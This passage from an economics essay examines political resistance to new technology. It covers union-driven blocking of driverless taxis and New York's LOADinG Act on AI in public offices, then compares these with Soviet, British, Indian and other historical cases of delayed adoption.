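New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting cities such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless trials if the companies paid a $1 million fee. She withdrew the plan in February 2026, before legislators formally considered it, citing objections from "stakeholders, including in the legislature". *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) calls the reversal a victory for an unusual alliance of unions, safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group backed by Uber. Two legislators introduced a bill to ban driverless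 taxis. Waymo's permit to test cars with a human at the wheel in New York City has since expired, and no company may run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

Hochul could have meant any member of that alliance by "stakeholders." The unions clearly opposed the plan, and she very likely dropped it partly because of them, but her statement doesn't show whether she was persuaded by their argument about jobs, by the advocates' argument about safety, or simply by counting votes.

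Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey's office planned to permit driverless taxis through an economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, summarises a *Boston Globe* investigation published on 30 November. According to the investigation, the state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, met labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, and the governor's office dropped the provision in the spring. Adame (2026), in *‘This affects our income’*, reports that the union represents more than 70,000 drivers, who had voted in May to form it.

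Paley told the *Globe* only that hearing from labour, employers and communities was essential to making policy. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, more bluntly called unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc". That is a reason a governor might listen to drivers, but Fagan was not in the meeting, so his remark is not evidence of why this governor did.

Drivers kept campaigning after the bill had changed. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that several groups testified about the economic and safety risks before a transport committee in the Boston area in October. A union has good reason to raise both, since a passenger who doesn't care about drivers' wages may still care about crashes.

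In Illinois, a bill for a driverless-car pilot programme had stalled by November while Waymo's cars were mapping Chicago's streets. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that drivers had raised concerns about losing their jobs. The Illinois case is weaker evidence than the Massachusetts one, because bills stall for many reasons and nobody has shown that the drivers stopped this one.

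### Competitors on the drivers' side

Drivers have had help from companies with their own reasons to keep Waymo out. Uber, for example, may lose passengers to Waymo. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, argues that Uber's support for a union campaign had more to do with Waymo than with workers. Uber evidently does not object to the technology itself, since it joined Apollo Go in July 2026 to start road tests in London.

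Uber's and Waymo's influence is hard to trace through their spending. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, found that an Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026, but that this lobbying was for cheaper car insurance. Waymo spent about $1.1 million in all. It has since funded an advocacy group, A Better Road Forward, whose advisers include a former head of the state's motor vehicle department. He said years of managing 3,000 unionised employees had taught him how to talk to unions.

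### What the crash figures show

In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College in New York published a report that found Waymo's cars less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles. Waymo pointed out serious errors, and the researchers retracted the report. Their revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury and 87 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report and 'Autokill' novel* (Nessen, 2026) describes the dispute. The team's leader, Sam Schwartz, is a former city traffic commissioner and taxi driver who had just co-written a novel about terrorists hijacking driverless cars. Because a sceptic led the team, its revised figures are more persuasive than Waymo's own claims.

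Waymo's record comes from cities whose streets, weather and habits differ from New York's. It has never run a driverless service in New York, so the figures don't show how its cars would perform there.

If the figures did carry over, delay would lead to more injury crashes. Suppose for-hire vehicles in a city have 1,000 injury crashes a year and driverless taxis could take over a tenth of their driving. At the revised rate, there would be about 62 fewer injury crashes a year, but an official who fears blame has little reason to take that reduction into account.

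Opponents point to specific failures. Federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in California, and the company has admitted that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin, Texas. Jefferson also cites a Johns Hopkins analysis that found the industry's safety data limited and inconsistent.

A low average crash rate does not rule out problems like these. When one human driver misjudges a school bus, other drivers don't make the same mistake, but a fault in shared software can affect every car in a fleet, as it did in the Wuhan outage. That outage blocked roads all over the city at once, but it would barely affect crash statistics because it injured nobody. Regulators can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence than an average crash rate.

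Supporters claim that driverless taxis would help blind passengers as well as improve safety. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York told reporters that human drivers sometimes refuse blind passengers who have service dogs.

### Telling safety from job protection

California had let Waymo expand, but in November 2026 it barred the company's cars from freeways. The state's motor vehicle department acted after cars entered construction zones, and called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the United States. The ban followed a specific failure and applied to the kind of road where it happened. Restricting city streets, where most taxi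 trips take place, would have done more to protect taxi drivers' jobs if that had been the regulator's aim.

A bill in Washington, DC, pursues both aims. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, held a ten-hour hearing in July 2026 and published a revised version in November. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the bill as the first attempt by a city to allow driverless taxis while also giving ride-hailing drivers the right to organise and bargain collectively. The bill would also cap each company's fleet at 200 cars and let officials limit remote supervisors' hours and the number of cars each may supervise.

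Limits on remote supervisors' hours are plainly meant for safety, and the right to organise is meant to help drivers, but the cap could serve either purpose. At 20 trips per car, a fleet of 200 would provide 4,000 trips a day, enough to test the service but probably too few to put most drivers out of work. A cautious safety regulator might choose a similar number. Once the cars had a good safety record, the council should be willing to raise a cap meant for safety, but it would keep one meant to protect jobs.

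The right to organise would also give drivers some power to enforce promises of compensation. They would lose that power as driverless cars replaced them, which is probably why a drivers' union would want the fleet cap as well.

### New York's law for public employees

Governments also decide how far machines may replace their own staff. In June 2024 New York's legislature passed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act. The act covered software that makes or helps make official decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. StateScoop's *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI* described it as the first state law of its kind.

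Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblyman Steve Otis had introduced the bill a year earlier to make agencies disclose such software, assess its effects and have people review its decisions. It contained nothing about jobs until three days before it passed. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* follows the law through its later revisions. The institute, a conservative think tank, opposes the job protections, but its account of the text is detailed and matches the unions' descriptions on the main points.

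| | Original law, December 2024 | Amendment, February 2025 | Expansion, December 2025 | Amendment, February 2026 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose jobs it protects | State agency employees | The same | Adds school districts and the state and city universities | Adds counties, cities, towns, villages and community colleges |
| Assessment of effects before use | Required | Repealed | Restored | Repealed |
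| Human review of decisions | Required | Repealed | Partly restored | Repealed |
| Disclosure | Automated decision systems, once, to the legislature | Tools used in employment decisions, every year, and a state inventory of AI systems | All automated decision tools, every year | Employment tools only, plus the state inventory |

The legislature twice passed rules on assessment and human review and twice repealed them before they took effect. The governor and legislative leaders had negotiated the repeals in private. In the memorandum for the first repeal, the sponsor called some of the rules unnecessarily burdensome. The governor signed the repealing amendment on 14 February 2025, according to the newsletter Byte Back.

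The job protections mostly grew, except that in 2025 the legislature removed a ban on giving machines future duties that employees would ordinarily perform, before the ban came into force. State agencies have had to follow the remaining rules since 1 July 2025. The Civil Service Employees Association's leaflet *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 19 December 2025 as the starting date for local government. The protections expire on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews them.

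### What an agency may and may not do

Under the current law, a public employer may not use an AI system in a way that displaces employees, moves their existing duties to the system or infringes their rights under a union contract. It must disclose tools that automate employment decisions, such as hiring, but it may use the tools it discloses unless they break another rule.

The ban on moving duties is the most restrictive part of the law. Suppose a county's clerks spend 2,000 hours a year sorting permit applications. The county buys an AI system to do the sorting, keeps every clerk on full pay and reassigns them to building inspections, which have a long backlog. On the Manhattan Institute's reading, the law forbids this because a machine has taken over a duty that employees perform today.

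The definition of AI covers only systems whose predictions, recommendations or decisions directly affect the public, and excludes basic automation. The county could therefore use a simple program that rejects any form without a signature. It's less clear whether a clerk could use an AI assistant to draft a letter and then sign it. No court has interpreted the main terms, and the law does not define "displacement".

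The law stops the county from reassigning its clerks, which would be unnecessary if it were meant only to protect incomes. The union may be defending control over work as well as pay, or the clerks may not trust the county to keep their posts once the machine is sorting the forms. The law removes that risk by requiring people to keep doing the work. It also makes bargains more difficult. India's bank unions accepted a limited number of machines in return for job security and allowances, but according to the Manhattan Institute, a union contract in New York cannot waive the legal protections.

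The unions' role in this law is much better documented than the drivers' role in Illinois or New York. The Professional Staff Congress, which represents staff at the City University of New York, said that it and New York State United Teachers had worked closely with lawmakers to draft the expansion, and that the result protected jobs. Empire Center, another critic, called the original law a play by the unions to avoid new technology. The unions don't deny that they wanted to protect their members from automation.

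### Has the law slowed adoption?

Nobody has measured this yet. The Manhattan Institute searched court decisions, rulings of the state's public employment board and other public records, and found no formal dispute under the law. Complaints can remain private for a year or more before a ruling, so some may be under way. Managers may also have dropped projects without telling anyone, which would leave no dispute to find.

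A case in Nassau County, on Long Island, shows what such a dispute might look like, although it did not arise under the LOADinG Act. In September 2025 the Civil Service Employees Association complained that the district attorney there was using automated systems to enter case information, and that this had reduced its members' overtime. It argued that the county should have negotiated first, and held a "Rally Against the Bot" the next month. The union relied on its contract and ordinary bargaining law, which gave it enough grounds to object without a special rule on AI. The Act may therefore have added less to the unions' power in some workplaces than its critics suppose.

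New York also had trouble managing AI before the protections began. In April 2025 the state comptroller found that New York had no working inventory of its AI systems, too little central guidance and no way to check whether agencies followed its policy on human oversight. Without an earlier inventory, researchers cannot compare the number of AI systems before and after July 2025. Federal agencies, which the state law does not cover, reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70 percent more than the year before. However, the federal total is weak evidence of what New York's agencies would have done without the law.

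The staggered start may allow a better test. If the protections slow adoption, state agencies should have fallen behind comparable local offices between July and December 2025, when the rules covered only state agencies. However, six months is a short time for government purchasing, and local offices may have delayed adoption because they expected the law to cover them too.

### The case for and against protecting public jobs

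Supporters argue that people should make decisions that could change someone's life. If an automated system wrongly stopped a family's benefits, the family would need someone who could understand and correct the mistake. New York State United Teachers (2025) used this argument to call for extending the law to schools and local government. The unions also argue that staff deserve a say when their work changes. The president of the Public Employees Federation called the law a "rational and thoughtful approach to managing the state workforce".

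The argument about accountability is stronger than the law that resulted. The law keeps duties with employees, so people stay involved in some decisions, but it doesn't require them to check a recommendation carefully or explain it to the family. The human review rules, which the legislature repealed, would have addressed the family's problem more directly.

Critics answer that the protection makes public services slower and more expensive. The Manhattan Institute points to a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute estimated that saving one minute on each of 143 million government transactions would free 1,200 years of staff time annually.

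The first two figures support the critics' case less than they seem to, because they come from workers who used AI while keeping their jobs and most of their duties. New York's law may permit much of that. The critics argue more convincingly that managers will avoid even permitted uses, since they risk a union complaint if they read the vague terms too generously but nothing if they read them too strictly. The largest savings might also come from handing whole tasks to AI, as in the county's sorting office, which the law forbids.

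Taxpayers here are much like Olson's scattered public, which is too large to organise against the unions. But in September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave unions only part of what they had asked for when he signed limits on the use of AI in patient care and in firing people, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026). New York legislators have proposed extending the idea to private employers, with a surcharge of 2 percent of business income on companies that replace more than a set number of workers with AI.

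## What the cases share and where they differ

Soviet factory directors, British Post Office officials and New York's public employee unions each slowed a new technology, but they had different powers and different things to lose. The delays in the table are approximate, since nobody knows how fast each technology would have spread without resistance.

| Case | Who could refuse | What they stood to lose | Means | Delay | What ended it |
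|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New machines and products in Soviet factories | Factory directors | Bonuses, skilled workers, easy targets | Not asking for them; hiding spare capacity | Decades | Nothing before the Soviet collapse |
| Oxygen converters and continuous casting in Soviet steel | The steel ministry and its works | Output during rebuilding | Keeping and enlarging old furnaces | Still in the minority about 30 years after first use | Nothing before the Soviet collapse |
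| Soviet computer network | Gosplan, the Statistical Administration, ministries | Control of information and budgets | Rival plans; refusing money | From 1959 onwards | The state never built it |
| Management computers in Soviet factories | Factory directors | Hidden reserves | Using computers mainly for bookkeeping | About 20 years | Little had changed by 1985 |
| New equipment at Shchekino | The chemical ministry | Money and labour it could use elsewhere | Slow approval; taking back the plant's savings | Two years for approval alone | Approval, after which builders ran late |
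| Telephones in Britain | The Post Office, the Treasury, councils | Telegraph revenue, control of streets | Royalties, short licences, refusing cables | 1880–1912, most clearly after 1892 | The state bought the network |
| The Life Insurance Corporation's computer in Calcutta | The clerks' union | Future jobs, a say in decisions | A strike; guarding the office | More than ten years | The union came to accept computers |
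| Branch computers in India's state banks | Bank unions | Jobs, control over work | Agreed limits on numbers and uses | About ten years | A wider agreement, then private competitors |
| Driverless taxis in China | City and national officials | Public calm; blame for accidents | Freezing permits | Several months, twice | Officials resumed permits |
| Driverless taxis in New York and Massachusetts | Governors and legislators | Union support | Dropping their own proposals | Since early 2026 | Nothing yet |
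| AI in New York's public offices | The legislature, at the unions' urging | Union support | A ban on moving duties to AI | Since July 2025 | Due to expire in July 2028 |

Outright bans are rare in this table. Most of the people in it taxed the technology, rationed it, put off a decision or never asked for it. The longest delays were Soviet, and several lasted as long as the Soviet system did. People write about cases like these because a technology was delayed, so the table can't show how common blocking is.

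### How the theories fare

Acemoglu and Robinson's political replacement effect explains less of the Soviet record than one might expect in a dictatorship. Khrushchev wanted the oxygen converter, and Brezhnev complained about enterprises that avoided innovation. The theory better explains the fight over the computer network, in which agencies below the top leadership each feared losing authority to another. It also fits China's first permit freeze, which officials imposed to calm angry drivers and lifted within months.

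In the model, rulers who face strong competition adopt new technology because citizens would punish them for refusing. This does not fit well with the governors of New York and Massachusetts, who dropped their driverless taxi plans even though they had elections due in November 2026. Olson's point about scattered losers explains their decisions better. Massachusetts has more than 70,000 organised drivers who will remember if the governor permits driverless taxis, while few voters will miss a service they have never used.

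The theory that people defend their incomes fits India's banks well, where the unions accepted machines in return for job security and allowances. It fits the Life Insurance Corporation less well, because a similar guarantee failed there. It explains the British Post Office better than any other theory, because officials became willing to undercut their own telegrams once they collected the revenue from trunk (long-distance) calls.

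Shleifer and Vishny's description of politicians who want jobs for their supporters fits the taxi cases and New York's law on public offices well. It does not fit the Life Insurance Corporation, where the government wanted the computers and the clerks did not, or the Post Office, whose main reason for taxing telephones was not to keep telegraph clerks employed.

Qian and Xu's theory about committees that reject projects in advance explains the fewest of these cases. The Soviet computer network fits it best, because the project was expensive, uncertain and hard to stop once begun. But the leaders who refused to fund it then spent about as much on separate factory systems, many of which did little, so strict screening hardly explains their refusal. The theory also fails to explain the case of the oxygen converter, whose advantages were in published reports.

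Fear of blame explains China's second permit freeze, which came after cars had stopped all over Wuhan. The output bonus gave Soviet directors similarly unbalanced incentives. But fear of blame doesn't explain why Gosplan and the Statistical Administration each wanted to run a very risky network.

All five theories assume that somebody wants a technology and somebody else resists it. In most Soviet factories, the director never asked for new technology, so nobody had to resist it. The bonus rules and the ratchet effect explain this better than any of the five theories. Directors had a separate motive, control of information, which helps to explain why they preferred process-control computers to management systems.

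### Were jobs a main motive in the Soviet cases?

Protecting jobs was probably a secondary motive. Soviet directors avoided new products as well as labour-saving machines, even though new products rarely threaten jobs. The published debate over the steel converter contained no sign of a ministry defending its workers.

Workers also had little reason to fear unemployment. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) cites figures showing that the share of unfilled jobs on factories' main shift rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 12.2 percent in 1985. Plants in the Russian republic that received money for rebuilding in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18 percent. If managers had only been protecting existing workers, employment at these plants would have stayed level. Some plants may have needed more people because they had grown, but Allen thinks managers were building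 up reserves of labour to meet future targets.

Job protection still mattered indirectly, because the rules on dismissals and the wage fund meant a factory gained little by replacing workers. In India's offices and among taxi drivers, by contrast, opposition came from the people who expected the technology to take their work, or their children's.

### Guilds, cartels and other private opponents

Every economy has had people who resist new technology, so comparing Soviet officials with an economy free of such resistance sets an unrealistic standard. Marx's *Capital* describes how authorities banned a loom that wove several ribbons at once. The town council of Leiden prohibited it after riots by ribbon weavers, and an imperial edict forbade it throughout Germany in 1685. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765, 80 years later, which is longer than Soviet central planning lasted. The edict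 did not apply in Basel, just outside the empire, which permitted the loom from about 1670 and became a centre of ribbon making.

Private firms have used the state in the same way. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) describes Japan's cement cartel, which made its members leave much of their capacity idle. Two companies with more modern machinery left so that they could expand. The cartel appealed to the government, and in December 1934 the minister of commerce and industry forced both companies to obey the cartel's limits. Japan's railway ministry, a state producer, drew up plans in 1930 to control buses and lorries, "with a view to protecting railway services from excessive competition".

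To find out how much such pressure matters in general, Comin and Hobijn assembled data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001. They had no direct measure of lobbying, so they used an indirect test. Producers of an old technology can hope to hold off a new one only if it is not vastly better. Telegraph companies had a chance against the telephone, but no courier could compete with the telegraph, which cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. If lobbying matters, weak courts, military rule and other conditions that make politicians easier to influence should slow technologies like the telephone more than those like the telegraph.

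Comin and Hobijn adjusted for each technology's usual progress in each period and for countries' income, schooling and electricity production. They then measured the extra effect of political institutions on technologies with a close competitor. These technologies spread faster under democracy and effective courts, and more slowly under military rule and where the legislature was more independent. Because people usually consider legislative independence good, the last result makes it harder to argue that the study only shows that well-governed countries modernise faster. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the combined effect equals about half of the remaining variation in how far these technologies had spread.

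The estimate of one half is less certain than the general finding. It is based on attributing the whole extra effect to lobbying that nobody observed, and it depends on judgements about which technologies were close competitors. When Comin and Hobijn used only changes within countries over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and were no longer statistically significant in their main classification, but the effect of the legislature remained.

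China's slow railway building, one of Comin and Hobijn's examples, also has explanations other than theirs. By the end of the 1800s China had 829 kilometres of railway, while Spain, with about a nineteenth of China's area, had 13 times as much. Comin and Hobijn blame boat owners and officials who profited from moving tax rice by canal. Chinese officials also feared that foreign railways would bring foreign control, and a country as poor as China would have built fewer lines anyway.

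The 23 countries include no centrally planned economy, so the study can't show whether planners blocked new technology more or less than others did. It does show that slow adoption under political pressure is common in rich market economies. Long delays before a technology first arrives are even more common. Another study by Comin and Hobijn, quoted in Glenbrook's *Technology Adoption*, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds an average delay of 47 years between invention and adoption. The Soviet Union was very quick by that standard, opening its first oxygen converter plant four years after Austria, but it was slow to spread the technology to its other plants.

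Private opponents of a new technology usually need an official to enforce their wishes, and that official's authority has limits. A cartel member can leave unless a minister stops it, and a driverless taxi company shut out of New York can operate in Phoenix. A Soviet inventor refused by one ministry could try another, but could not set up a factory and take the first ministry's customers.

### When governments sold state firms

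Privatisation offers another way to separate the effects of state ownership from those of a particular industry. *Privatization's Impact on Private Productivity* (Schmitz and Teixeira, 2004) looks at Brazilian iron ore, which state-owned and private companies mined side by side. After the government sold the state companies in the 1990s, output per worker rose sharply both at those companies and at the ones that had always been private.

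Schmitz and Teixeira conclude that selling the state companies also made private firms in the same industry more productive. If so, studies that look only at the firms a government sells will understate the gains. But when everyone in an industry improves at once, there is no unaffected group to compare them with, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the sales from those of Brazil's tariff cuts and the end of very high inflation in the 1990s. Output per worker can rise because of better machines, fewer surplus workers or both, so the gains do not measure how much technology the state companies had refused.

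Private ownership alone had not made North American iron ore mines efficient. Their output per worker hardly changed in the decade before the early 1980s, then doubled within a few years when they risked losing customers to much cheaper foreign ore. Most of the gain came from new work practices.

Employees of state firms have good reason to fear a sale. *The Impact of Privatization of State-Owned Enterprises on Workers*, which also studied Brazil in the 1990s, found that the wages of people already working in the privatised companies fell by roughly 25 percent relative to those of similar workers elsewhere. It was reasonable for an Indian bank clerk to distrust promises about reform.

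### Export controls and the pull of defence

Western export controls, rather than officials resisting change, may explain some of the Soviet lag. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales of militarily useful technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. The controls must have hurt most in computers and electronics, where Soviet factories could not easily make equivalent parts.

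Western export controls explain much less elsewhere. The Soviet Union did not need Western permission to use continuous casting, a technology it was selling to Japan. When it did import machinery, civilian industries often took years to get it working. CoCom also aimed its controls mainly at weapons technology, the field in which Soviet industry lagged least. Special priority helped arms factories get around the restrictions, which again suggests that the state's treatment of civilian industry mattered more than the embargo.

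A stronger rival explanation is that the armed forces took the best researchers. Allen cites evidence that defence ministries received most of the additional research resources in the decade before 1985, and that the number of new machines and devices introduced each year fell from the 1960s onward, mainly in the civilian sector. The gas industry had high priority, yet the Nevskii factory never managed to build a reliable 25-megawatt compressor for the pipelines. The most successful large model was a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry.

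Soviet productivity growth fell from 1.5 percent a year in the 1960s to −0.5 percent in 1980–85. Allen calculates that if the Cold War caused all of that fall, it accounted for more than half of the slowdown in economic growth. This estimate is a maximum, because Allen also blames bad investment for a large part of that fall.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found only some evidence that defence spending contributed to the decline, and only modestly. According to the blog Nintil, they also found that civilian research grew substantially between 1959 and 1984. Good researchers could still have been scarce, because a civilian institute with a larger budget could lose its best engineers to a missile bureau. Either way, the diversion to defence explains a shortage of new designs better than it explains why factories failed to use existing ones.

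### The dispute over the growth slowdown

Economists have argued for decades about why Soviet growth slowed. Why Soviet technology lagged is a different question, since it also lagged in the years when growth was fast. Allen uses these estimates of average yearly growth, in percent.

| | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National output | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
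| Capital (machines and buildings) | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Productivity | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The productivity row shows the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour, capital and land. It depends on the assumed elasticity of substitution, which is how easily machines can replace workers. If 100 workers already have 100 spades and the enterprise can only buy more spades, another 100 will add almost nothing, so the elasticity is close to zero. The elasticity is much higher if the enterprise can buy excavators instead.

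In 1970 Martin Weitzman argued that the Soviet elasticity was only about 0.4. His formula for output was

Y = A(hK^−p + (1 − h)L^−p)^(−1/p),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology, h is the weight on capital (0.639) and the elasticity is 1/(1 + p). The next table uses this formula to show how much output grows each time a country doubles its capital but has no more workers. It starts with one unit of each.

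| Elasticity | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43% | 21% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 53% | 47% | 41% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |

With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.4, growth fades even if technology keeps improving at the same rate and every official does his job. Easterly and Fischer confirmed a figure of about 0.4 with later data. But they also found that, after accounting for investment and education, Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world.

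Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple error in Easterly and Fischer's calculations. According to the figures in Saul (2017), *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, correcting it raised the estimated elasticity from 0.37 to 0.75, which makes their explanation much weaker. Easterly and Fischer accepted the correction in their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008) but said that a modified model still gave a low elasticity. *Productivity versus elasticity* (2015) used a different method and found both a low elasticity, about 0.25, and falling productivity growth, which left the dispute open.

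Allen thinks the low elasticity is an illusion. Japan also invested heavily, putting 38 percent of output into investment in 1989 against 35 percent in the Soviet Union. Yet its output per head went from a third below the Soviet level in 1950 to two and a half times the Soviet level in 1989. If accumulating capital were enough to slow growth, Japan should have slowed down as well. Allen argues that Soviet leaders wasted the money they invested, and that wasted capital looks in the statistics like capital that cannot replace labour.

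Much of the waste came from refitting old factories instead of building new ones. In steel, the share of investment spent on re-equipping and expanding existing works rose from 60 percent in 1970 to 80 percent in the following decade. Soviet planners' own studies showed that extra capacity cost 55 percent more in an old works than on an empty site. Between 1975 and 1985 the industry's capital grew by 55 percent, its workforce by 9 percent and its output by only 10 percent. Huge sums also went into Siberian mines and oilfields as the easier deposits ran out.

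Allen concludes that the directors carried out their orders but the orders were bad, which conflicts with most of what Berliner wrote. Allen also points to the cement industry, where plant engineers experimented a good deal and improved their kilns without waiting for a central laboratory. The incentives Berliner described were also old, and if they did not change around 1970, it is hard to see how they could have caused a sudden drop.

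The same incentives may do more harm in an old factory than in a new one, because installing machines in a working plant interrupts production. A director refitting such a plant also has a strong incentive to use the money to build up reserves. Allen's own evidence supports this, since planners had no reliable standards for how many workers a refitted plant needed, and managers took advantage. The leaders' decision to refit old plants and the managers' behaviour inside them seem to be two parts of the same explanation. In Siberia, by contrast, the cost came from geography and a policy of self-sufficiency, so better conduct by directors would not have helped much.

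### Catching up and exploring

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey offers another explanation of the timing in his 2025 book *How Progress Ends*. He argues that a central bureaucracy is good at catching up, because it can pour resources into technology that others have already proved. Decentralised systems are better at exploring, because many people can try different ideas when nobody knows which will work. The same system can therefore succeed for 40 years and then fail without having changed. In his 2025 article *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey adds that Soviet planners had no benchmarks for judging factories when the technology was uncertain. He worries that state control in China and the dominance of a few large American companies could do similar damage to AI.

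Allen's simulations give the first half of the argument some support. In 1928 the Soviet Union had few machines and many underemployed peasants. Allen estimates that if the country had invested heavily in industry but limited its factories to hiring workers whose output covered their wages, it would have had capital worth 259 billion roubles in 1939. With output targets and soft budget constraints, the figure rises to 318 billion. Soft budgets put idle people to work in this period, although they later protected bad factories.

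The review *Freedom and the Future* in the Claremont Review of Books dismisses the early growth figures as mostly "party claims and figments" and argues that much of the output did not meet people's needs. The second point is fair, since unwanted steel still counts as growth. But the table above uses Western recalculations, which put growth well below the official Soviet figures.

Other critics think Frey is too kind to markets. FEPS, a European think tank, argues that he overlooks market failures and the abuse of corporate power. Jewell's *Book Review* in The Arts Fuse points to Bell Labs, which did pioneering research because its parent company, AT&T, had a regulated telephone monopoly to pay for it. Jewell adds that state telephone monopolies in Europe and Asia helped develop digital switching and early mobile phones. Sweden's early state telephone network is another example, though it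 had a private rival.

Steel is harder for Frey to explain than telephones. Soviet engineers explored continuous casting early and successfully, but the planners failed to install a proven machine in one works after another, which is the sort of task Frey expects a bureaucracy to do well. They did better with complete new plants, at home and in China. Frey's distinction between catching up and exploring fits computers, where nobody knew what to build. For steel, it mattered more whether the new machine was going into a factory that already had a target to meet.
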